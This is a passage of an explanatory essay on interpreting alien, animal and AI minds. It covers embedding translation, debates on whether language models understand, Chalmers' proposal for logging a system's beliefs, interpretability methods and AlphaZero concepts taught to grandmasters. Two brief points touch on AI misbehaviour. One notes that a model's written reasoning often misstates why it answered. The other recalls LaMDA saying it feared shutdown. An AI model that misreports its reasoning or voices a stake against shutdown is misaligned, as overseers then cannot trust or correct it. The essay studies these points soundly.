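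These results are several years old, and the researchers could measure success only because people had already deciphered both scripts. Someone had also told the program which language to use for comparison. Nobody can do that for Linear A, an older Cretan script, because no related language has been identified. Scholars can approximate the pronunciation of many Linear A words from the signs it shares with Linear B, but most of the texts remain unintelligible. Ventris also had help from outside the texts. He guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns such as Knossos, and a newly excavated tablet soon supported his decipherment because the word he read as "tripods" appeared next to drawings of them.

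No human language is known to be related to whale communication. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Shafi Goldwasser, David Gruber, Adam Kalai and Orr Paradise, 2023) doesn't assume that the source and target languages have similar structures. It relies on the idea that a wrong translation will eventually turn a sensible message into an absurd one.

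Checking translations for absurd results could be a powerful way to eliminate wrong ones. Suppose there are a million possible ways to translate whale sounds into English, only one of them right, and each wrong one has a 10 per cent chance of producing an absurd result for any given message. After 100 messages, we would expect about 27 wrong translations to remain. After 200, the expected number would be below 0.001. This assumes that each message is an independent test. A wrong translation that always makes sense, like the one that swaps "rain" and "umbrella" in the second version of the table, would never be eliminated.

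Goldwasser and her colleagues proved, for two simplified models of language, that translation errors become rarer as the language becomes more complex and as the speakers and the translator have more common ground. They checked these results on artificial data. They concluded that animal communication may be possible to translate if it is complex enough, though they have not translated any whale communication.

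The method resembles Davidson's principle of charity in that it rejects interpretations that make the speakers talk nonsense, so it depends on knowing what would be nonsense for them. We can guess that a whale is more likely to mention squid than rabbits because we know where whales live and what they eat. The visitor could make similar guesses about the townspeople if she had her record. With only the transcript, she might see nothing absurd in a translation that has them complaining whenever their washing stays dry.

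### Do different models arrive at the same structure?

If every intelligent system organised the world in the same way, the visitor's concepts would always relate to one another as human concepts do. Some researchers have found signs of this in artificial systems. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, because they are modelling the same reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

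Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang, Vitaly Shmatikov and John Morris used a strong version of the hypothesis in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a whole text, and two models give the same text quite different numbers. The researchers trained a program to convert one model's embeddings into another's without using any text that both models had processed. The converted embeddings had a similarity of up to 0.92 to those the second model would have produced. For some pairs of models, the program also matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without a mistake.

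This is impressive evidence that the shape of a cloud of embeddings can be enough to match it with another. The researchers could even recover some information about the original documents from the converted embeddings, because they knew what the second model's embeddings stood for. But both models had learnt from human writing, probably much of it the same, which could explain much of the similarity between their embeddings.

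Comparing models of text with models of images is a better test, because their data are less alike. In the comparison by Huh and colleagues, the highest scores were about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that the models shared roughly one in six of an item's nearest neighbours. They asked whether this was strong agreement with a lot of noise or poor agreement.

Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić re-examined the evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They found that the usual measures of similarity tend to go up as networks get larger, even if the networks are no more alike. To correct for this, they compared each score with scores from data in which they had shuffled which items corresponded. Most of the apparent convergence in overall shape then disappeared. Text and image models still matched to some extent in which items were neighbours, but not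 in how far apart those items were.

Such models may agree that a dog is more like a wolf than like a teapot, but the matching in the table also relied on exact distances. Even this agreement may arise partly because people choose both what to photograph and what to write about. Nobody has tested a system whose data were not shaped by human interests, and the visitor might be such a system.

### Whether the traces of human life are enough

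Language models have learnt from the writings of people who told jokes and buried their parents. People still disagree about whether the models share enough of human life through these writings to understand our words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

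Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, think models don't understand. They asked GPT-3, a 2020 model, whether it had had any strange experiences, as in a survey about the Covid pandemic. It answered that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. Readers easily identify with the writer of this answer, but GPT-3 had had no such thoughts.

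Durt and colleagues follow Wittgenstein in holding that meaning comes from use, and unlike Bender and Koller, they don't separate form sharply from meaning. Writing is part of how people use language, so statistics about writing capture part of what words mean. But people also use words while they cook, quarrel and comfort one another, and little of this gets written down. Durt and colleagues compare a language to a glove that living hands have shaped and that a model moves with no hand inside. The model's writing is convincing because much of what people write is already made up of familiar phrases. For example, when Google's model LaMDA produced a statement that it had a deep fear of being shut down, it was repeating a cliché from science fiction.

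This explains a good deal about the models of that time, but an explanation in terms of patterns doesn't by itself exclude understanding. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, warn against moving from "it predicts text" to "it only predicts text". A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. Durt and colleagues can answer that their explanation is simpler, since it accounts for the same output without appealing to understanding. How good this answer is depends on whether patterns of wording account for everything the models can do.

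Cappelen and Dever take users' observations of ChatGPT as their data. A user asks it for the capital of France, it answers "Paris", and she says that it understood her question. Hundreds of millions of people talk about it this way, although they know that it is a machine. Cappelen and Dever argue that a system that answers questions must know what words mean, and that to know this it must have beliefs. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They call the octopus thought experiment a "weird little story" and give no weight to people's reactions to it, which they consider much less informative than billions of real conversations.

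Bender and Koller argue that a model can't talk about Paris because it isn't grounded, meaning that it lacks the right connection with Paris. Cappelen and Dever reply that we know it can talk about Paris, so it must have whatever connection is required. In an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they tried to explain what this connection might be. They now think we can be more confident that models talk about the world than that any theory of reference is true.

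They also argue that a model is in contact with our world through our texts, as we are through our eyes and ears. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and it was 99.9 per cent confident that a marble drawn at random was red. When they added that the drawn marble was small, its confidence dropped to zero. They count this as changing a belief in response to evidence, since being told something is one way to find it out.

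Cappelen and Dever's case depends heavily on users' judgements, and Durt and colleagues give a reason to distrust those judgements. People see intentions even in geometric shapes moving on a screen, and some users in the 1960s thought that ELIZA, a very simple chat program, understood them. If everyone has the same tendency, a billion judgements are hardly better evidence than a few. Cappelen and Dever could reply that we rely on the same tendency when we judge that other people understand us. But we can also see how people act on what they hear, as when the man in the bakery hears that it is raining and opens his umbrella. Models that can carry out instructions on a computer now provide some evidence of this kind too, and it deserves more weight than answers about Paris.

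Cappelen and Dever also admit that training can't have consisted of telling the model things, because it didn't yet understand English, so they need to explain how it began to understand. Wittgenstein's pupil can begin because he already responds to a teacher's encouragement and disapproval. Models get slightly similar feedback when, after learning to predict text, they are trained further on people's rankings of their answers. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that this stage can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world, and not just about which word comes next. The model learns from the rankings which answers people prefer. This doesn't make it care about rain, but the discussion of "cruel" gave no reason to think that an interpreter has to share a concern to learn what it is.

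### What would count for either side

Durt and colleagues expect models to follow familiar patterns of wording. Their view would gain support if models went wrong whenever the wording suggested one answer and the situation required another. In an old puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. Suppose we tell a model that the boat holds all three. If it still answers that the farmer should make seven crossings, it is repeating the puzzle's usual solution. If it reliably answers that one crossing is enough, and also solves altered puzzles that can't have been in its training data, patterns of wording become a much less plausible explanation for its answers.

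A harder test would use an activity that nobody has written about. The townspeople might invent a game with its own equipment and its own words for clumsy, daring and unfair moves. We could give a model and some human newcomers the same one-page description of the game and ask them to apply the words to moves it doesn't mention. Durt and colleagues should expect the newcomers to do better, especially where it helps to know how losing one's balance or being cheated feels. If models did just as well at many such games, it would be hard to argue that they lacked something important because most of life goes unwritten. A model that failed might still understand other words well.

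Evidence for or against Cappelen and Dever's view is harder to specify. Their view gains support if people who have worked with a model for years, and know its typical mistakes, still find that they can best explain its behavior by saying it understood or misunderstood them. It would lose support if these people took back such explanations, as most users of ELIZA presumably did once they saw how it worked. Cappelen and Dever insist that mistakes alone don't prove that a model lacks understanding, because people are also biased, forgetful and inconsistent. That is true of any single mistake, but if they let no pattern of mistakes count against understanding, they could hardly treat a pattern of successes as evidence for it.

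## Understanding alien and artificial minds

Suppose the townspeople try in turn to understand the visitor as she talks with others of her kind. They would probably do worse than she does, because she has a complete physical record of them and they have nothing like that for her. But even with equally good evidence, one side might succeed where the other failed.

### One-way translation

*Three Kinds of Alienness* (Eklund, 2024) calls one language alien relative to another if it has kinds of expression that the other lacks. In propositional logic, for example, a basic sentence is a single symbol with no parts, and speakers can only negate such symbols or join them with words like "and" and "or". Predicate logic adds names, predicates and a way of saying "every", so it is alien relative to propositional logic, but not the other way round.

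Suppose some creatures speak a language of the simpler kind. Their symbol P is true when Anna is asleep, and Q is true when Ben is asleep. We can translate everything they say. But when we say "Everyone in the house is asleep", their closest translation is "P and Q". This works as long as Anna and Ben are the only people in the house. If Carla comes in and is awake, our sentence becomes false and theirs stays true. They could introduce a new symbol for our whole sentence, but they would need another for "Everyone in the garden is asleep", another for "Everyone in the house is hungry", and so on without end.

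In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) compare a painting with a description of it, which captures some of what the painting represents but has to leave some out. They suggest that an AI system's contents might include ours and add to them, or that ours might be the richer ones. Each side could also be richer in some respects. The visitor may have concepts for physical patterns that nobody in the town has noticed, but lack the townspeople's concept "cruel". Each side would then understand only part of what the other said.

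### Whether we could talk to extraterrestrials

D. Ellis (2024), in *If an alien could talk, could we understand it?*, thinks it is logically possible for us and an alien to understand each other's languages. But our forms of life may differ so much that we never have enough in common to do so. Ellis's guiding principle is "whereof our forms of life differ, thereof we cannot understand one another". Ellis expects that we would need a lot of luck to succeed unless evolution or a similar process had made our ways of living alike.

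Taken literally, this principle applies to one subject at a time. If the aliens reproduce very differently from us but build bridges much as we do, it rules out understanding what they say about their young, but not what they say about bridges. We would completely fail to understand them only if their lives differed from ours in nearly every way. The objection to Wittgenstein's readers also applies to Ellis's principle. An interpreter may only need to know how the speakers live, without living that way herself.

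An article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, gives reasons for cautious optimism about communicating with aliens. If the laws of nature are the same everywhere, human and alien descriptions of them should be equivalent, so science is a good subject to begin with. The aliens may communicate in sounds we can't hear, but this is mostly a technical problem, and we already speed up whale songs to make them audible. Wings and eyes have each evolved several times on Earth, and the article suggests that minds may also evolve similar features independently. Creatures that handle objects and deal with one another would probably distinguish past from future and agents from objects, and, if they reproduced biologically, relatives from strangers.

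The linguist Noam Chomsky is more pessimistic about grammar. He holds that people are born with a universal grammar, and that if a Martian's language violated it, we could not learn that language "the way that we learn a human language". His view leaves open whether linguists could work out such a language by patient study, as chemists work out the structure of a molecule.

Shared physics is a good reason to expect that we could match an alien's words for numbers or hydrogen. The argument from evolution is weaker, because all animals with wings and eyes evolved on one planet and share distant ancestors. Even if that argument is right, knowing that aliens distinguish relatives from strangers wouldn't tell us what they think they owe to each.

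### Fieldwork on an alien language

In *Investigating the foundations of meaning in a xenolanguage*, the linguist Andrew McKenzie (2022) recommends beginning the study of an alien language by finding out in which situations its speakers accept a sentence and in which they reject it. He compares this to an eye test. An optometrist can't see what her patients see, but if two of them give the same answers at every stage, she can conclude that their eyesight is equally sharp.

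Linguists who start work on a human language often use a list of over a hundred words for things that all people know, such as water, arms and fathers. McKenzie takes 25 words from one such list and estimates that a human language might have matches for 20 of them. He expects an alien could translate only a handful at first, since fog, flowers, grass, laughing and hands may all be unfamiliar to it. Using the list also requires the linguist and the speaker to already share a language for asking the questions.

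The linguist could point to things instead, but then she faces a worse version of Quine's "gavagai" problem. If she points at a dog and says "dog", an alien may think that she means the dog's colour or smell, or that she is claiming the dog or offering it as a gift. McKenzie takes some encouragement from history. When the French explorer Jacques Cartier reached the villages along the St Lawrence River in the sixteenth century, his expedition wrote down enough words for modern linguists to identify the language as Iroquoian. With a basic vocabulary and a lot of gestures, the two sides came to communicate about certain things. But both sides were human, and McKenzie expects such methods to work only with aliens who don't divide up the world in a massively different way from us.

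Aliens might, for example, not separate things from events as we do. "Four thousand ships passed through the lock" can describe 4,000 ships passing once each or 1,000 ships passing four times each. McKenzie suggests that the alien version of this sentence might not be ambiguous. The aliens might also have no words for "I" and "you". All human languages distinguish the speaker from the person addressed, but an alien language might instead mark who began the conversation or who is the most important person in it.

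Once the linguist understands a few sentences, she can change one word at a time and see what difference it makes, as the farmer's guest did with "kesh" and "nul". This works only if the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts. McKenzie warns that a language without this property would seriously hinder the work. He also asks whether aliens would talk in order to cooperate, as we usually assume people do. If they didn't, the linguist might record a hundred answers without knowing that they were bluffs or moves in a game. If they did, they could correct her, which would give her an advantage over the visitor, who can only watch.

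### Languages built from other parts

Jorge Luis Borges imagined a language with no nouns, in which "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund points out that this is still a familiar kind of language, because it has verbs. He is interested in languages whose words belong to no category we know. He imagines an explorer who returns from a distant planet and reports that its inhabitants have successful science and technology but use no nouns, verbs or adjectives, and that logicians can't restate the inhabitants' statements with names, predicates and "every". She learnt the language by living among them, and some of them learnt when it was appropriate to say each of our sentences. But they couldn't believe any of our simple sentences, because they found it incredible that the world contains objects with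 properties.

Eklund considers what he calls the disguise objection. If someone explains an example of an alien sentence in English, it may be an ordinary sentence in disguise, and if he refuses to explain it, we may doubt that it means anything. Eklund replies that this shows only that it is hard to argue for alien languages by giving examples, not that there are none. That seems right, because the creatures with only P and Q would have the same difficulty with any example of "every", and we know that "every" means something.

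Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that human languages can represent anything that any language can. Suppose angels use the word "flurg" for something that none of our words stand for. We can introduce a word, F, and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund had objected that F would not represent this thing in the way "flurg" does. Richardson answers that we can also construct expressions whose parts correspond to those of the alien expressions. In his example, the crossbar of the letter A stands for Socrates and the upside-down V for being wise, so the whole letter displays the structure of the fact that Socrates is wise.

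Richardson considers a language alien if people would need mental resources that they don't use for human languages to understand all of it directly. Someone understands a sentence directly if she takes in its content when she hears it, as the man in the bakery does, and indirectly if she only knows that it means such and such. We might be able to speak an alien language and state what its sentences meant, yet lack the kind of understanding we have of our own. Ellis could accept much of this, since Richardson defends our ability to represent what aliens talk about and leaves open whether we could ever follow their conversation as they do.

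### Alien contents and alien metasemantics

We may have to interpret a strange machine before we meet any extraterrestrials. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways in which an AI system could be alien. It has alien contents if its outputs mean something that no human language can express. It has an alien metasemantics if its outputs get their meaning in a different way from our words. A system could have either without the other.

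To illustrate alien contents, they imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It indicates that the factor is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that doctors haven't yet named, or it might not fit any of our categories, such as "disease" or "violence", in which case we would hardly know what to look for.

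They illustrate alien metasemantics with GPT-3. Its sentences might mean what ours do because they follow the conventions of English. But its training relied heavily on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, so what its sentence "snow is white" means might instead depend on how the archive extracts and stores text.

A theory of this kind needs limits. Otherwise, someone could claim that the quartz crystals on the upper left side of his pet rock mean that it is snowing, and that rocks simply mean things in a different way from people. Cappelen and Dever compare judging such a claim to identifying a recession among creatures who have no banks or jobs. If the creatures barter, a change in their bartering that slows their economy might be a recession, but their all needing haircuts could not be. Similarly, we can ask what contents are for and whether the rock's crystals could serve that purpose.

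Their fullest example is an AI system that helps guide the world economy and is very hard for us to understand. Suppose someone tells us that the content of each of its outputs is a probability distribution over sets of strategies for certain games. One output might give a probability of 0.7 to one set of strategies and 0.3 to another. The outputs have these contents because of games that the system simulates, both internally and with other systems, and because of how major stock market indices react to them.

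To decide whether these are really contents, Cappelen and Dever consider how we use contents to judge whether people act rationally and change their minds for good reasons. The economic system doesn't act or form beliefs as we do, but given its design, we can judge it by how well it guides the economy and how well it organises itself to find opportunities to do so. If crediting it with these distributions makes the best sense of it as something we can judge in this way, the distributions are contents, but we can't say anything similar about the rock.

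We have used English only to say what kind of thing the supposedly alien contents are, so Eklund's disguise objection does not seem to apply. Similarly, we can say that a painting represents a face without being able to put into words everything it shows about the face. The system's games might be so complicated that nobody could follow even one of them.

### Finding a match or learning the concept

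A follower of Davidson might object that a radical interpreter can always produce some translation, so there are no alien contents. Cappelen and Dever give two replies. We might see that a system was sorting objects intelligently but find that none of our categories matched its sorting. Or radical interpretation might be impossible to begin, because it requires a speaker with beliefs and desires, or at least rational action, and an AI system may have none of these.

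The first reply refutes any follower of Davidson who says that translation always works, but not Davidson himself, who allowed that parts of a language may fail to translate. The second reply applied better to GPT-3 than it does to systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, because those systems give an interpreter more behaviour to explain. Cappelen and Dever themselves later concluded in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT has beliefs.

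One of two proposed remedies for failed translation is "bridging", which means finding contents of our own that correspond to the alien ones without being the same. For example, "Ouch!" expresses pain, while "I am in pain" reports it. On some theories, "Ouch!" has no truth condition and so can't be a translation of "I am in pain". But a listener who takes "Ouch!" as a report will still know to fetch a bandage. To find such a match for an AI system's output, we would again have to ask what role the output plays.

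The other remedy, "integration", is to acquire the alien contents ourselves. We could introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever feature the system detects when its red light flashes. If "gloobish" just means "has the feature that makes the red light flash", this is easy but achieves little. Cappelen and Dever point out that we could also define "iliadic" as meaning whatever the first line of the *Iliad* means in Greek, and someone who knew no Greek still wouldn't know what the line means. We want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, as it does for the system.

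It is harder to say how we could achieve this, because it depends on what gives the system's outputs their meaning. If the meaning comes from the system's interactions with other systems, we might learn it by taking part in those interactions for long enough. If it comes from conventions of trust and truthfulness, we may have no way to join in, because an AI system may be unable to take part in conventions.

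These difficulties affect what rules we can give AI systems. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined a law that no robot may injure a human being or, by failing to act, allow one to come to harm. Cappelen and Dever point out that we can't give this law to an AI system that has no concept of injury or harm. The law might still be useful if we could find a concept in the system that is suitably related to ours and state the law in terms of that. For example, we could check whether facts about human flourishing determine the concept's content.

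Two closely related concepts can still give different results in new cases. Wittgenstein's pupil continued a number series as his teacher did up to 1000, and then differently. A system might count broken bones and lost blood as harm, exactly as we do, but not humiliation. Language models have learnt from a great deal of human writing about harm, so they may well have a concept closely related to ours, but we would still have to find out where it differs.

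### A log of what a system believes and wants

People who study an AI system can record nearly everything that happens inside it, which they could not do with extraterrestrials. In this respect they are in the visitor's position, with a complete record of a mind that may be quite unlike their own.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes using this access for a new form of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour, and Lewis's starts from physical facts about Karl. Chalmers starts from the algorithm a system is running, its internal states and, where necessary, its surroundings, and asks what the system believes and wants. Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, but Chalmers thinks interpreting a machine is much closer to one.

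The aim is what he calls "thought logging", a running list of the system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete list is impossible because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so the log might include only the attitudes active at the time.

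Listing the concepts active in a system would not be enough to understand it, because the concepts of killing and of humans could both be active whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to what it represents, since believing that banks often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from having this as a goal. Some philosophers deny that machines have beliefs. Chalmers replies that we can use less demanding notions, since even a thermostat in some sense represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70.

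Inferring a system's attitudes from its inner workings requires a theory of content, and no complete theory exists. Chalmers thinks two principles from existing theories will help. A state may represent what it carries information about, or what the system uses it for. Researchers used both principles to study a network that played the board game Othello. They trained a classifier, known as a probe, to tell from the network's internal activity whether there was a black piece on a particular square. They then changed the activity to the pattern for a white piece, and the network made moves that suited a white piece there. The probe showed that the activity carried information about the square, and the change in moves showed that the network used that information.

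Chalmers discusses several other methods, mostly in studies from 2024 or earlier. Each requires people to supply part of the interpretation:

| Method | What researchers do | What they have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a classifier to detect a chosen fact in a network's activity | The fact, and whether it is true in each training example |
| Causal tracing | Disrupt a network's activity, then restore it piece by piece to find where it stores a fact | A sentence that states the fact |
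| Sparse auto-encoders | Convert activity into a form in which only a few units are active at once | A label for each unit |
| Chain of thought | Read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers | Trust that the writing reflects how the model reached its answer |

Researchers used causal tracing to find where a language model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changed the stored location to Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who had come to believe the tower was in Rome could both give that advice and complete the sentence.

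A 2024 study used sparse auto-encoders to analyse Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The largest auto-encoder had 34 million units, of which only around 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretable meaning, although Claude supplied the interpretations. One unit responded mainly to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Such results show which concepts are active, but not how they combine into a thought or whether that thought is a belief or a goal. A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences, but it often misstates why the model gave its answer. Chalmers expects thought logging, which would record a system's beliefs and goals over time, to take decades to achieve.

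The format of the log also relies on human categories. It divides a system's states into goals and judgements, as people do with one another, and it expresses each as a sentence that can be true or false, using words for things we already distinguish. Chalmers accepts that we may have to replace belief and desire with more general notions, that some contents may be more like maps than sentences, and that others may need a new notation. But if we used the present format for the economic system, we might get a log that was readable and predicted the system well, but whose entries were only the nearest matches to what the system represented.

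### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess programs let researchers look for concepts that people don't already have. DeepMind's AlphaZero learnt chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many close correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. This gives some support to the idea that minds facing the same problems arrive at similar concepts.

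*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different program, which plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early stages of the program's processing, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the later stages. They conclude that the later stages drift towards alien representations. These stages may instead mainly represent which move to play, and so keep less information about the features of the position.

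Methods that look for human concepts can't discover any others. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts without a list of concepts. It compares lines of play that AlphaZero chose with worse ones AlphaZero considered. Suppose AlphaZero described each position with three numbers, and the next two positions were (1, 4, 2) and (3, 5, 2) in the chosen line but (1, 2, 6) and (3, 1, 7) in a worse one. The second number is higher in the chosen line at both steps, so it may represent a goal of AlphaZero's play. The third is lower at both steps, so it may represent something to avoid. In reality, one of the two layers searched has 16,384 numbers, and the method looks for a weighted combination of as few of them as possible.

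The researchers then tested whether they could teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero by showing it examples. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A second test kept a concept only if positions from AlphaZero's games accounted for it consistently better than positions from human games did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. At these rates, fewer than 20 in every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests. However, a concept that players already knew could pass the second test if they rarely had reason to use it.

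In the final stage, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles, studied its solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
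| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, their accuracy rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king. In AlphaZero's calculated line, White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally avoid, and still has the better position. If the pawn had not moved, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

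This is an example of Cappelen and Dever's second remedy, since the grandmasters learnt to apply something nobody had put into words. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the examples of a concept have in common. But four players is a very small group, and the researchers recognise that the new puzzles may have been easier, or that the grandmasters may just have learnt to look for stranger moves. The researchers compared the chosen examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught the grandmasters, so it is uncertain how much these players learnt about the particular concepts.

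Their method also relies on some human categories. It assumes that a program has plans, that plans have reasons, and that each reason corresponds to a simple pattern in the program's numbers. The grandmasters also knew AlphaZero's goal in advance, because winning at chess is the same for a program as for a person. Someone trying to learn "gloobish" might not know what the system was looking for, or what would count as finding it.
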